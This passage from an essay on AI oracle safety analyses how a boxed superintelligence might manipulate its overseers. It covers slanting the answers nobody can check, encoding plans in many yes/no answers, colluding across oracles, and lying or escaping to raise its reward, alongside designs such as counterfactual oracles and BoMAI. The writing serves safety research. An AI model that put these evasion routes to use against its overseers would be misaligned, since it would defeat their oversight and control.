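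The machine in the dementia laboratory faces a similar problem if it wants the overseers to choose the compound that needs hourly measurements. Unless it has some clue about which compound that is, its answer will steer them to it no more often than a coin flip would. How well the machine can steer the overseers with its answers therefore depends partly on what it learns from their questions, which gives them a good reason to limit what they reveal.

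But a little information can sometimes give access to much more. Mckernon and Shovelain discuss John Wentworth's conjecture that observing N extra bits allows a system at most N extra bits of optimization, meaning control over the outcome. Wentworth rejected it after considering a short password that unlocks a long message. Mckernon and Shovelain reply that a password is useful only to a machine that can follow up on it, which input boxing prevents. In the dementia laboratory, though, the overseers follow up for the machine. Knowing which compound leads to the monitors works like a password, because the laboratory will open the wider channel itself.

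Nobody knows how many bits a superintelligence would need to escape, and a limit low enough to be safe might also prevent it from finding any cures. *Failures of throttling logical information* gives a rock as an example of an agent that is very safe but not useful.

### Spelling out a plan

The limit on a yes/no answer is much firmer, but it applies to each answer separately, and overseers may ask thousands of questions. A proof sketch on LessWrong uses this to argue that even a yes/no oracle is dangerous. In the sketch, a superintelligent oracle wants to maximize some function. It first answers every question correctly to gain people's trust, and meanwhile works out which procedure would best achieve its goal. Any finite procedure can be written as a string of zeros and ones, and yes/no answers can reproduce that string if people ask "is the first bit 1?" and then ask the same about each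 remaining bit. The oracle works the string into its answers, and people who trust it carry out the procedure without foreseeing the result.

One reader objected that nobody would ever ask such a question, let alone n times, and that it would be easy to prevent. This is a good objection to the sketch as written. A plan doesn't take effect just because a record of answers contains it. If green and red lights are equally common and appear in random order, any given sequence of ten will turn up about ten times in 10,000 answers, but nothing will happen because nobody reads the record as instructions.

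Another reader imagined a bad actor asking the machine, one bit at a time, for a program to take over the world. That would get around the yes/no rule, but the machine wouldn't have to manipulate anybody because the person would already want the program.

The sketch becomes more plausible with ordinary questions. A chemist looking for the best dose might ask whether it is above 64 milligrams, then whether it is above 32 or 96, and so on. Seven answers pick out one of 128 doses. If the chemist goes through a molecule position by position and asks which of two chemical groups should go there, twenty answers specify one of about a million designs. Each question is sensible, and the laboratory ends up making the molecule that the machine's answers specified. A written plan would take many more answers, about 3,000 for a page of 3,000 letters at one bit per letter.

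In *How to safely use an optimizer*, Fischer (2024) tries to get useful results from an untrusted oracle by adding constraints until very few acceptable outputs remain. One commenter pointed out that the oracle can still choose whether to answer, which gives it one bit per query. The commenter wondered whether it could conquer the world "in one awkwardly delivered kilobyte or less", and answered "Maybe". A kilobyte is about 8,000 bits, so a laboratory that asked 20 questions a day would take more than a year to receive it. Fischer agreed about the danger, and thought it would be worse if the oracle could trick people into asking more questions, asking different ones or relaxing the constraints.

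### Answers that overseers can check

An answer can carry a full bit without giving the machine any choice. If someone asks whether 2,147,483,647 is prime, the correct answer is yes, and anybody with a laptop can confirm it. The person who asked may learn something, but the machine can't change the answer without risking exposure. When the overseers can't check, the machine can answer either way, so it controls up to one bit. If they can check 950 of 1,000 answers, the machine can safely choose only 50 bits, but these still allow about a million billion different sets of answers.

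Some answers, such as whether a drug will have a side effect in twenty years, would take too long or cost too much to check. Others, such as whether the evidence is strong enough to start a trial, depend on judgement.

Armstrong's suggestion of random checks works very well for answers that people can verify. Suppose the machine has slanted 50 of 1,000 answers, and the overseers check 60 at random. Each check has a one-in-twenty chance of landing on a slanted answer, so the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or 95%. The machine's intelligence doesn't help it if it can't predict which answers they will check. It could improve its chances by slanting fewer answers. If it slanted only five, the same 60 checks would catch at least one about a quarter of the time.

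All of this assumes that checking a slanted answer always exposes it. Suppose instead that the overseers can't verify 200 of the 1,000 answers, and that the machine has slanted only 50 answers, all among those 200. About 12 of the 60 checks will fall on unverifiable answers and be inconclusive, and the other 48 will find nothing wrong. Even checking all 800 verifiable answers would not catch the machine, and the clean results would make it look trustworthy.

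*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* avoids this problem by assuming, like Yampolskiy's one-bit protocol, that people ask only questions they could answer themselves with enough time. They would then exhaustively test perhaps a thousand answers.

A laboratory with more money could check some answers that it otherwise couldn't. Each time the machine chose between two drugs, the laboratory could test both with a probability of 10%. If the machine had slanted 20 such choices, there would be an 88% chance that the laboratory tested at least one of them. But a single bad recommendation would prove very little, since an honest machine would also be wrong about nearly half of the closest choices. The overseers would need enough trials to see a pattern, and by then they would have acted on most of the advice. They could also ask several oracles, if they were sure that the oracles weren't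 colluding.

To slant only the answers its overseers can't check, the machine has to know which ones those are. That depends on the laboratory's instruments and budget and on the overseers' patience, which are the kind of thing their questions reveal. The overseers could exploit this by keeping one method of checking secret. If the machine didn't know about a second laboratory, for example, it might slant an answer that laboratory could test.

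### Questions fixed in advance

A reply to the LessWrong proof sketch suggested that people could plan all their questions in advance and show no reaction to the answers. Ten yes/no answers carry at most 10 bits whether or not the overseers do this, but with a fixed list, the machine's answers don't affect what it reads next. If each answer determines the next question, there are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible questions, and the machine's answers select which ten the overseers ask. It could steer them towards subjects that reveal more about the laboratory, or towards questions whose answers nobody can check. Each new question would also show it how people had reacted to its last answer.

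Engineers would call the fixed list open-loop control, like a heater on a timer, and the conversation closed-loop control, like a thermostat. The machine can still learn from the questions on a fixed list, but it can't learn from people's reactions, which makes it hard for the machine to correct a manipulation that isn't working.

However, the list would slow research. The chemist who found the best of 128 doses with seven questions chose each threshold after seeing the previous answer. With a fixed list of thresholds, the chemist would need 127 questions to be sure of finding the dose. Seven fixed questions would be enough only if they asked for the binary digits of the dose, which is the strange kind of question the proof sketch depends on.

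A laboratory will also write its second list of questions after reading the answers to the first. If it sent a hundred questions every three months, the machine would get feedback four times a year instead of every day. Like a reset, this would hamper a plan that needed constant adjustment much more than it would hamper a steady preference for one line of research.

### Bits and consequences

The number of bits in an answer depends on how many possibilities it distinguishes and how likely they are, but not on how much they matter. In the comments on *How to safely use an optimizer*, the writer gwern described what an oracle might do with one unnoticed binary choice. People ask it for a plan to cure cancer, and the plan needs a database. Two common products would work equally well, and the oracle picks the one with default passwords that users often forget to change. Outsiders find the unprotected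 database within hours and copy the oracle from the backups, and soon thousands of people are running it without restrictions.

Fischer replied that the laboratory could easily prevent this by keeping the oracle's computer off the internet. Another commenter objected that gwern had chosen an important bit, not a random one. Fischer's constraints would leave the machine to choose between two complete outputs that happened to satisfy them, and two such outputs would seldom differ in exactly the way it needed.

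That second reply is convincing when chance selects the options, but in the dementia laboratory people select them, and they ask about a choice because it matters to them. By the time they ask whether compound A is better than compound B, years of chemistry have reduced millions of possible molecules to two. The machine's one-bit answer then decides which drug the laboratory tests first and whether anybody has a reason to propose connecting the monitors.

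## How much a powerful mind could work out from little data

The number of bits in a question limits what any reader could learn from it, but most readers learn much less. A cardiologist looking at a heart trace will notice signs of an old heart attack that the patient would miss. The argument's second claim is that a capable enough reasoner can turn the bits it receives into a model of human biology, thinking and desires. People have mostly debated this through thought experiments, the best known of which puts humans in the position of the boxed mind.

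### A message from the stars

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* is set on an Earth where the average person would score 140 on our IQ tests and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to change, one per second, each becoming exactly 256 times brighter or dimmer. People read the changes as ones and zeros. Neighbouring groups of 32 bits are nearly alike, and the whole sequence nearly repeats after 16,384 bits, so they lay the bits out as a grid 512 groups wide. The changes stop after about seven weeks and 4,194,304 bits, and the next grid arrives ten years later.

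By then two theories have survived. One is that the grid shows objects in a five-dimensional space, and the other is that it encodes a cellular automaton, an array of cells that change according to a simple rule. To avoid theories that fit only the data they came from, scientists show brilliant students the first 32 rows and check whether the students' theories predict the other 224. The second grid fits small movements in the five-dimensional space and looks nothing like what the automata predict. After the third, the scientists have to make major revisions to the physics, but the fifth contains almost no surprises.

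Millennia later, the grids show tentacled creatures trying to teach the word for "rock". The humans conclude that they live in a simulation and that the creatures running it are not very intelligent. Their evolutionary psychologists work out how such creatures might have evolved and how to persuade them, while everyone pretends to be stupid. When the creatures finally explain how to signal back, the humans persuade them to grant internet access, and soon have tiny machines working in the creatures' world. The conversation lasts three of the creatures' days, which is half a billion years for the humans.

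Yudkowsky accepted that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a given amount of data. On average, one more bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by probability, and it reveals nothing about things wholly unrelated to it. He thought even Einstein came nowhere near this limit, and he complained that people assume it must be close to what they could manage themselves.

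However, his humans have a great deal of evidence by the time they turn to psychology. They receive one grid every ten years, so after 3,000 years they have 300 grids, or more than a billion bits. The dementia laboratory sends its machine far less. If the overseers ask 20 questions a day, each with 200 letters carrying the maximum 940 bits, they will need more than seven months to send as much data as one grid. The humans in the story can also compare the creatures' minds with their own, and they have a science of how minds evolve. The second claim depends on getting from seeing a creature to knowing how to persuade it, which the story covers in a few sentences.

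### The falling apple

Yudkowsky followed the star messages with a bolder claim about a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam. By the third frame, he wrote, it would have come up with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as "a hypothesis under direct consideration", though he didn't say it would believe the theory. It might guess the theory from the first frame if it could see a bent blade of grass.

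In 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long reply. The physicist took the claim to mean that the machine would rank Newton's law of gravity among its top hypotheses after three frames, and would give general relativity a decent probability after one frame of the apple and one of the grass. The physicist grants that the first few frames would be very informative. Two frames in which the apple has turned slightly might be enough to suggest solid objects in three dimensions, and a third would let the machine consider acceleration. But the 21st frame of a steady fall adds almost nothing to the first 20.

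Extra frames also can't separate theories that predict the same frames. A Bayesian reasoner, which starts with a probability for each theory and revises it as evidence arrives, compares theories A and B like this:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(data | A) / P(data | B)]

The last fraction compares how well the two theories predicted the data. If they did equally well, the fraction is 1, and the reasoner keeps whatever preference it started with. titotal listed several theories that predict a falling apple as well as Newton's does, such as that the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or that the ground might pull on everything with the same constant force. Two apples falling side by side would seem to count against Newton's theory, since they don't visibly move towards each other. They don't because the attraction between them is a few trillionths of a newton, billions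 of times weaker than the push of a gentle breeze.

The reasoner could try using Ockham's razor to choose the simplest theory. But to explain the fall by Newton's law, it has to assume that something out of view is about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything it can see. A constant downward force is simpler, so the reasoner would choose the wrong theory. The evidence that favours Einstein over Newton came from Mercury's orbit and from starlight that bends by less than a thousandth of a degree as it passes the sun, and a video of an apple contains neither. titotal also illustrated the post with pictures of an apple and a field of grass, then revealed that both were computer graphics. The software used to make them included neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's, so a machine that deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they showed.

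In the LessWrong discussion of *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, one reader defended Einstein's theory as a natural first guess. The reader argued that Newton's theory may look simpler only because people learn flat geometry first, and that a mind familiar with the mathematics of curved spaces might find the two about equally simple. titotal accepted this for someone who already knew the physics that Einstein knew, but not for a machine with three pictures. Another reader guessed that the basic laws of physics would fit into less than a kilobyte, whereas a few images contain megabytes. The best reply was that the machine also needs "bridge rules" that connect the laws to the pixels. It has to work out that a camera on a planet is pointing at a piece of fruit, which takes much longer to specify than the laws do.

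The reader who had defended Einstein's theory declined to defend the three-frame claim, and thought Yudkowsky sometimes claims more than his larger point requires. This seems right. Yudkowsky's exact words are hard to refute, because a vast mind could be considering almost any theory. But a theory is of little use to the machine until it has some evidence favoring that theory over its rivals.

### From physics to people

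Yudkowsky expected so much from a few frames mainly because he thought physics was "not that complicated in an absolute sense". Human desires are complicated, because they come from a long evolutionary history full of accidents. Two early readers of the story, Nick and Marcello, argued about this difference. Nick doubted that a machine could deduce human psychology from a video of a falling rock, since many alien species could have made the same video. Marcello replied that it might learn such things as the strength of gravity, the density of the air, the colours that the camera's makers see, and that they see at all instead of using sonar. Nick agreed that such clues would narrow the possibilities, but thought they would still "radically underdetermine manipulation strategies".

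Astronomers also have to work from little data. A reader of titotal's post pointed out that they can detect a planet around another star from a slight periodic dimming of the star, and even guess at the planet's weather patterns, but can't tell what its inhabitants would find beautiful. titotal added that astronomers can work out this much only because of all the experiments people have already done on Earth.

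Nick's objection is much weaker for an overseer's questions than for a video of a rock, because the questions are often about people and always come from the people the machine would have to manipulate. The machine may also not need a full model of their psychology. To steer the dementia laboratory towards compound B, it mainly has to guess that people who ask which compound is better will tend to follow the answer, which is true of almost any creature that asks for advice. It would need a far more detailed model to predict whether the chemist who had always preferred compound A would accept the answer or demand a second opinion.

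### Searching and experimenting

According to another of titotal's readers, Yudkowsky has put the complexity of the laws of physics at only about 500 bits, which is less than one 200-letter question can carry. But there are 2⁵⁰⁰ strings of 500 bits, or about 10¹⁵⁰, and no computer could try them all. When a critic said that the machine would need wide background knowledge to learn anything from the rock, Marcello replied that in principle it could try every possible body of background knowledge and keep the one that best explained the video. He conceded that in practice nobody has that much computing power. Still, as he also said, intelligent minds can find shortcuts through searches that look impossible.

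Even a machine that had found the right laws might not be able to work out their consequences. Some systems have what Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, calls computational irreducibility, which means there is no quicker way to learn what they will do than to follow them step by step. Quantum mechanics poses a similar problem. To store the exact quantum state of an aspirin molecule's 94 electrons, even on a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, an ordinary computer would need more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. So the machine couldn't learn about a chemist by calculating up from quantum theory.

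A powerful mind might not have to simulate its overseers in full detail to predict them. Wolfram argues in *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* that irreducible systems always contain "pockets of computational reducibility", simple features that let a mind jump ahead without simulating every detail. People rely on such features when they predict that bad news will upset a colleague without modeling the colleague's neurons. But people learn these regularities by living among other people, and a machine that knew nothing about humans would have to find them in the overseers' questions.

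titotal's most general objection is that no amount of intelligence can replace the right observations. Physicists found their laws by isolating one variable at a time, often with equipment they had built for the purpose. One of Yudkowsky's readers put it more simply: you have to drop a rock and compare it with a rock you didn't drop. The machine with the webcam can only watch.

An oracle can do slightly more than watch, because its answers affect what people do next. Suppose it says no to something the overseers can't check, and they respond by asking the same question in different words. It has learned how they take unwelcome news, which is useful for manipulating them. But at 20 answers a day these experiments would be slow, and the oracle couldn't easily tell whether its answer or something unrelated had caused the reaction. Resetting the oracle or using a fixed list of questions would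 rule out most such experiments.

### Codes and unexplained files

When the story appeared, a reader, Will Pearson, asked for a proof of concept, such as giving three frames to a limited version of an ideal reasoner. Yudkowsky answered that any AI able to pass such a test would already be deadly unless somebody had made it safe. He may be right, but this leaves the claim without a direct test, and people have tried only smaller ones.

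In one contest, LessWrong readers received a file with no explanation and had to work out what had generated it. According to *Alien Message Contest solution*, they were given two weeks and solved it in two days. The program behind the file took numbers x and y from the front of a queue and added three new ones, xy + 1, x − y and y − x, to the back. The organiser took the result as some evidence of the power of intelligence, but admitted that the puzzle was too easy. The numbers were in a standard computer format, and the file recorded everything the program did instead of a few measurements from something larger. The organiser wrote a program of similar length for the follow-up, *Challenge*, but would have been "shocked" if anyone had solved it, which suggests that even a short rule can be very hard to find.

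In *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, SforSingularity (2009) cited a program by Schmidt and Lipson at Cornell as evidence for Yudkowsky's view. The program had found physical laws in measurements of moving objects. The commenter SilasBarta objected that the researchers had picked an easy system, reduced the video to a few variables and told the program what kind of law to look for. He compared this to giving a machine 89 of the 90 bits in the right hypothesis and then acting surprised when it finds the 90th. Yudkowsky agreed, and called the work "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

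In the dementia laboratory, though, the overseers would make their own data easier to interpret. They want the machine to understand their questions, so they use words and formats that they have taught it. People who write messages for aliens also try to make them easy to decode. According to Science News, scientists gave the Arecibo radio message 23 columns and 73 rows because both numbers are prime, which might help a reader to arrange the bits correctly. *Decryption of messages from extraterrestrial intelligence using the power of social media* (Heller, 2018) describes a public challenge to decode an invented message from space. The rules, which the Max Planck Institute for Solar System Research published, included questions about the senders' typical height and lifetime. The overseers don't intend to teach the machine anything about human bodies, but to get a useful answer about an adult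 dose, they have to give it some idea of what an adult is.

### Five questions from the laboratory

Suppose the dementia laboratory's machine knows science and enough plain language to read a question, but has never encountered a human. The overseers might begin with a question that looks like pure chemistry: *Does the compound stay dissolved at 37 °C and pH 7.4?* Because the numbers are so specific, the machine can guess that somebody cares about a slightly alkaline liquid at a steady, moderate temperature. But it can't tell whether the liquid is in a body or a factory tank, and it learns almost nothing about what the overseers want.

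*Would a patient absorb less of the drug after a meal?* Now a body is much more likely than a tank, and this body takes in food at intervals. The overseers also seem unable or unwilling to control when patients eat. The machine can't tell whether the patients are free to do as they like, forget their instructions, or are too numerous to supervise.

If overseers ask a boxed superintelligence whether a drug would cause a stroke in more than one patient in a thousand, the question reveals that a body can suffer a harm called a stroke, that the overseers think about harm in terms of frequencies, and that they may accept a little of it for the sake of a benefit. The question doesn't reveal why they want to avoid strokes, which a manipulator would want to know. They might pity the patients, fear punishment or worry about sales.

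The fourth question is *Could patients tell from the side effects whether they were getting the drug or a placebo?* A placebo is a dummy pill that looks like the real one. There would be little reason to ask this question unless patients' beliefs could change how they feel, or at least what they report. So the machine has evidence that people are suggestible, know they are, and sometimes hide information from one another to keep beliefs from biasing their conclusions. It still doesn't know which beliefs are easiest to change, or whether the overseers are as suggestible as their patients.

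Suppose the overseers ask, "Will the ethics committee approve the trial if we leave out patients over 80?" They evidently need other people's permission and will change their plans to get it. They also seem to think that the machine may be able to predict people. An honest machine that knows so little should light the amber lamp, but it learns from the question anyway. It still can't tell what the committee objects to, or whether the overseers share the objection.

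The machine learns about bodies most easily, because chemistry and physics already rule out most alternatives. It has much more trouble with desires, since people with very different desires can ask the same question. Yudkowsky's view looks strongest for the question about placebos, because a good reasoner could learn far more from it than any chemist meant to reveal. titotal's view looks strongest for the question about strokes. A hundred more questions about the risk of strokes would not show whether the overseers are motivated by pity or fear of punishment, just as a hundred more frames would not distinguish Newton's law from a constant force. But one question about who would have to compensate the patients might reveal the motive, and the overseers could ask it at any time.

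### Machines with and without human data

A machine trained on enormous amounts of human writing, as language models are, would learn different things from the same five questions. It would already know about placebos, ethics committees and the fear of strokes, so it would learn almost nothing about people in general. But it would learn that this laboratory is planning a trial with a placebo, fears that side effects will spoil the comparison, and expects trouble with its committee over the oldest patients.

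The second claim therefore means something different for each machine. A machine raised without human data would have to build its whole model of people from the questions. It could probably work out a fair outline of human biology and a few useful facts about how people reason, but it is much less likely to learn in detail what people want, at least from a few hundred questions. If a machine is trained on human text, its developers have already supplied most of the model. titotal's objections hardly affect that machine, and titotal wrote that no real AI of human-level generality would be anywhere near as constrained as the one with the webcam. It is still uncertain how much the machine trained on human text could find out about particular overseers, but researchers can measure this in existing models.

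Yudkowsky's story, titotal's reply, and the exchange between Nick and Marcello are all about minds that start with no data about their captors. Drexler's minimal learners and Mckernon and Shovelain's input boxing are attempts to keep a machine in roughly that state, which Chalmers also wanted to do. Withholding the books on Babcock and his colleagues' reading list makes sense only if the machine hasn't already learned what is in them. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had an intermediate case in mind, an oracle that learns about people when the overseers need to ask about them. Vinge's human prisoner is much closer to a machine trained on human text.

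Developers would struggle to build a machine that was good at medicine without giving it human data. Chemists have studied many compounds because of what they do to people. From a library that listed painkillers, sedatives and antidepressants with their effects, a machine would learn that the creatures outside feel pain, lie awake and become unhappy, and roughly which molecules change that. To keep their machine ignorant of all this, the designers at the dementia laboratory would have to leave out most of pharmacology, which would help it find a drug.

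## Formal models of when an oracle gains by manipulating its users

The argument's fifth claim is that the machine would have a reason to manipulate its overseers, which doesn't follow from its understanding them. Suppose the dementia laboratory gives its boxed superintelligence one point for each correct yes/no answer, and that training has made the machine choose whatever answers bring it the most points in total. The overseers plan to ask 10,000 questions, and the machine expects to get 80% of them right. After the first 1,000, it works out that a false answer to a certain question would lead the overseers to buy it more computers, and that it would then get 90% of the remaining questions right. It would lose at most one point by lying and gain about 900. Even if the plan had only a 1% chance of working, lying would raise the machine's expected score.

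The oracle could also raise its score by getting the overseers to ask easier questions. If they only asked whether small numbers were prime, it would never be wrong. It gains from both computers and easy questions because its score adds up over many questions and its earlier answers can affect the later ones, so nobody has to give it a desire for either.

An oracle would gain even more by controlling how its answers are scored. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) explains this with AIXI, an idealized reinforcement learner (a system that learns to choose actions that bring high reward). AIXI considers every explanation of its rewards that a computer could simulate, including that they depend on which key somebody presses on a certain computer. Since that is true, AIXI would probably come to believe it, and would take over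 the key if it could find a way. Nobody can build AIXI, because its calculations are impossible in practice, but any laboratory that rewards correct answers also has to base the reward on which answers it records as correct.

### Two objections to the motive

Yudkowsky was right that an oracle needs some goals to direct its thinking, but a program can search for the answer to a chemistry question without comparing how different answers would affect chemists. Whether a machine makes that comparison probably depends on its training. If developers adjust it according to what happened after people read its answers, they favour versions whose answers had effects that the training rewards, a pressure they don't create by adjusting it only to fit a fixed set of records.

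A second objection is that the general argument for power-seeking is too broad. The best-known version is Stuart Russell's, which Conitzer quotes in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*. A machine that has to fetch coffee will fail if somebody switches it off on the way, so it has a reason to disable the switch. Russell expected the same of machines with "more or less any definite objective". Conitzer explores an exception, a machine whose main goal is to be shut down. It has no lasting reason to preserve itself, although it might still seek power to get itself shut down.

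The argument also shows only that power would be useful, not that seeking it would be the machine's best choice. If the laboratory's machine already got 99.9% of its answers right, more computers could gain it only about nine points over the remaining 9,000 questions. If the overseers caught it lying and switched it off, it would lose nearly all 9,000. Lying would be worthwhile only if the chance of getting caught was below about one in a thousand. So the motive is weak for a machine that finds its questions easy and whose overseers check its answers, but neither condition holds in the dementia laboratory.

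*Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, published by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio in September 2026, offers hypotheses about how current training might produce such aims. Developers first train a language model to imitate writing by people, who had goals of their own. Then they use reinforcement learning to make it better at solving problems, completing tasks and pleasing the people who rate it. Bengio thinks that rewarding models for winning approval may explain why they flatter their users. Self-preservation might come from imitating people, or from pursuing other goals, since a system has to keep running to achieve almost any of them. When he writes that a system "seeks" something, he means only that it behaves as if it did.

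Conitzer describes an experiment in which training produced an aim that nobody had specified. Researchers rewarded game-playing agents for curiosity, and the agents learned to avoid dying because death sent them back to the start, which had become too familiar to bring them any reward. This is good evidence that training can produce such aims, but it is weaker evidence about an oracle, because those agents acted over many steps and collected rewards along the way. A developer can choose to reward an oracle differently, and formal models help show which choices would remove the motive to manipulate users.

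### An oracle that can always escape

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, model the problem as a Markov decision process, which lists the states a decision-maker can be in, the actions it can take and the rewards it receives. The oracle starts in the state where someone has just asked it a question. It can choose one of the outputs o₁, o₂, …, oₙ, after which the process ends, or the output e, which gets it released. Only escape brings the highest possible reward, so any intelligent oracle will choose e.

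Armstrong and O'Rourke admitted that nobody knows how easily answers can manipulate people or what precautions people would take. They deliberately assumed the worst, because a design that is safe against an oracle like this should also be safe against a weaker one. Their model assumes that an oracle can escape through its answers and would want to, so it isn't evidence for either. It is useful for testing designs. They proposed one design that removes the reward for escaping and another that removes e from the list of outputs.

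### Answers that nobody reads

The first design is the counterfactual oracle. Most of the time, the laboratory shuts the oracle down as soon as it has answered, gives it no reward, and only then reads the answer. Occasionally, at random, the laboratory hides the answer from everybody instead. An automatic system waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure, and write the reward as

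R = I_E S(F, o)

where F is the quantity that the overseers ask about, o is the oracle's answer and S is a score for accuracy. I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't.

The score has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning the oracle gets the highest average score by giving the expected value of F. One such rule is −(F − o)². If a drug is equally likely to help 20 patients or 40, the answer 30 scores −100 on average and the answer 40 scores −200. With such a rule, the oracle does best by answering E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer.

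A manipulative answer would gain the oracle nothing, because the oracle earns a reward only when no one reads its answer. This holds for answers of any length, so the overseers could let it write whole pages. But the oracle must not be able to predict which answers the laboratory will erase, or it would have no reason to answer the others well.

The design also deals with self-fulfilling predictions. Suppose the overseers ask whether compound A will reach patients within ten years. If the oracle says yes, or if they hear nothing from it, they will fund the compound, which will then have a 60% chance of succeeding. A "yes" therefore has a 60% chance of being right. If the oracle says no, they will drop the compound, so "no" is certain to be right. An ordinary oracle rewarded for accuracy will therefore say no, even if it has no plan to escape and no interest in later questions. A counterfactual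 oracle will say yes, because it predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the difference with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the prediction, company i made a profit of 26 − i. When people did see it, the profit was 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and people saw a prediction of 6, it made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

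The network learned only from cases where its prediction was erased. Its error in those cases fell to zero, but its error for published predictions did not. If it perfectly predicts what each company would make without publication, a company whose prediction is published will make 30% more than predicted. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published predictions would instead predict 10.5 for the company that would have made 6. That prediction would be exactly right, but only because publishing it would raise the profit to 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The experiment confirms that the reward works as the formula implies in a simple case. The network had no means of escape and no model of people, so the experiment doesn't test whether the design would restrain a superintelligence.

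The laboratory also has to find out what happens after each erasure. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work, which is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after every erasure. If the dementia laboratory asked 20 questions a day and erased one answer in a hundred, it would have to test something about every five days without seeing the oracle's advice. It couldn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer.

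The automatic judge must also be impossible to manipulate, and the erased answers must stay hidden. Conitzer considers a similar arrangement in which people look at an AI's work only after shutting it down. He points out that the work might still contain a trick to make them restart the AI outside its sandbox, because the AI might suspect that they were looking all along. A counterfactual oracle that cared only about its reward would have no use for such a trick, but one that had picked up another aim in training might use it, and people would read nearly all its answers.

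### Short lists of safe answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design is the low-bandwidth oracle. People read its answers, but it can choose only from a list of individually safe answers. The overseers might estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. In the extreme case, the oracle answers a single yes/no question, and Armstrong and O'Rourke thought it "highly unlikely" that either answer would get it released.

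That seems right for most questions, but whether an answer is safe depends on the question as well as the list. A "yes" is harmless if the overseers asked whether a molecule dissolves in water, but it lets the machine escape if they asked whether to connect it to the internet. In the dementia laboratory, a "no" to compound A leads to a proposal to connect the machine to patients' monitors, which nobody foresaw when they approved the list. The model requires a safe list, so overseers would have to establish that the list is safe for each question.

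They also need to make the reward episodic, so that it depends only on the current answer. In the example at the start of this section, the machine sacrifices one point now to gain 900 later. With an episodic reward, the 900 points wouldn't count, so the machine would have no reason to tell the lie. Without an episodic reward, the oracle could give a series of answers that were each safe but together got it released. Resetting the oracle after each answer does not make its reward episodic, because a machine with no memory could still prefer answers that would bring rewards to its later runs.

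However, if the laboratory waits for the results of a three-year trial before it rewards an answer, the episode lasts three years. During that time the oracle could gain from anything that improved the trial's result, including a connection to the patients' monitors. Short episodes remove this motive, but then the overseers have to judge the answer before they know whether it was right.

Self-fulfilling predictions are another problem for this design, because people always read the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are *top answer preserving*. To test a question, the overseers check whether the answer that would earn the most if nobody heard it would still earn the most once people had heard it. The question about compound A fails because "yes" would earn more if nobody heard it, but "no" earns more once the laboratory reacts to it. A question about tomorrow's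 weather passes easily.

Some useful questions have no answer that the overseers can look up later. If the oracle recommends a research project and the laboratory funds it, nobody knows how the other projects would have done. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle according to how much better its choice did. This would help the dementia laboratory a great deal, but the laboratory would have to pay for two trials instead of one.

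Armstrong and O'Rourke note that a sufficiently intelligent oracle could deduce what the laboratory was looking for even if the laboratory didn't say exactly. People could then ask it for things they can recognize but not define. But the oracle could make this deduction only if it knew a lot about the people it serves, and other designers try to keep that knowledge out of the box. Armstrong and O'Rourke relied on the reward and the short list to make it harmless.

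### Five bits and five bits

Suppose the overseers are confident that any message of up to five bits is safe, which allows 32 possible answers. They want to ask a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits. They could have one oracle give the first five bits and another give the last five, but they would have checked only that each half is safe, not that all 32 × 32 = 1,024 combinations are. Similarly, bleach and ammonia are each fairly safe to use alone but give off a poisonous gas when mixed.

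If the laboratory can verify the first half of the answer before it runs the second oracle, it avoids the problem by rewarding the first oracle and shutting it down before starting the second. But if it can verify only the complete answer, both oracles are waiting for their rewards at the same time. Each could supply half of a dangerous message, and both would gain if the message got them released.

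The oracles might coordinate without communicating. Two copies of the same program could each work out what the other would do, much as two friends who lose each other in a city might both go to the main station. Conitzer raises the related possibility that an AI might treat its own choice as evidence about what similar AIs will choose, and help them because it hopes they will do the same. Oracles with different designs would probably find this harder. Still, the 5 + 5 example shows that a laboratory can't establish that a thousand answers are safe together by checking that each is safe on its own. A single oracle whose reward adds up over a thousand questions has the same opportunity, and it doesn't have to coordinate with anyone.

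### An agent in a sealed room

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, extend the use of episodic reward with BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types text to it, reads its replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door moves, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. Otherwise, the episode ends at a time limit.

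BoMAI chooses its actions only to increase its reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has already received all the rewards for that episode, so it gains nothing by influencing the outside world. Cohen and his colleagues call an agent like this unambitious. It is an exception to the general argument for power-seeking, even though it can write whole sentences instead of choosing from a short list of answers.

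It is difficult to make sure that BoMAI believes this. It learns a model of the world from experience, and several models might fit that experience equally well. In the true model, its reward is whatever the operator gives it, while in another it is whatever number ends up stored in a certain memory cell. If nobody had ever tampered with the memory, BoMAI's experience would not help it tell these two models apart. If it believed the second, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would eventually tamper with the cell.

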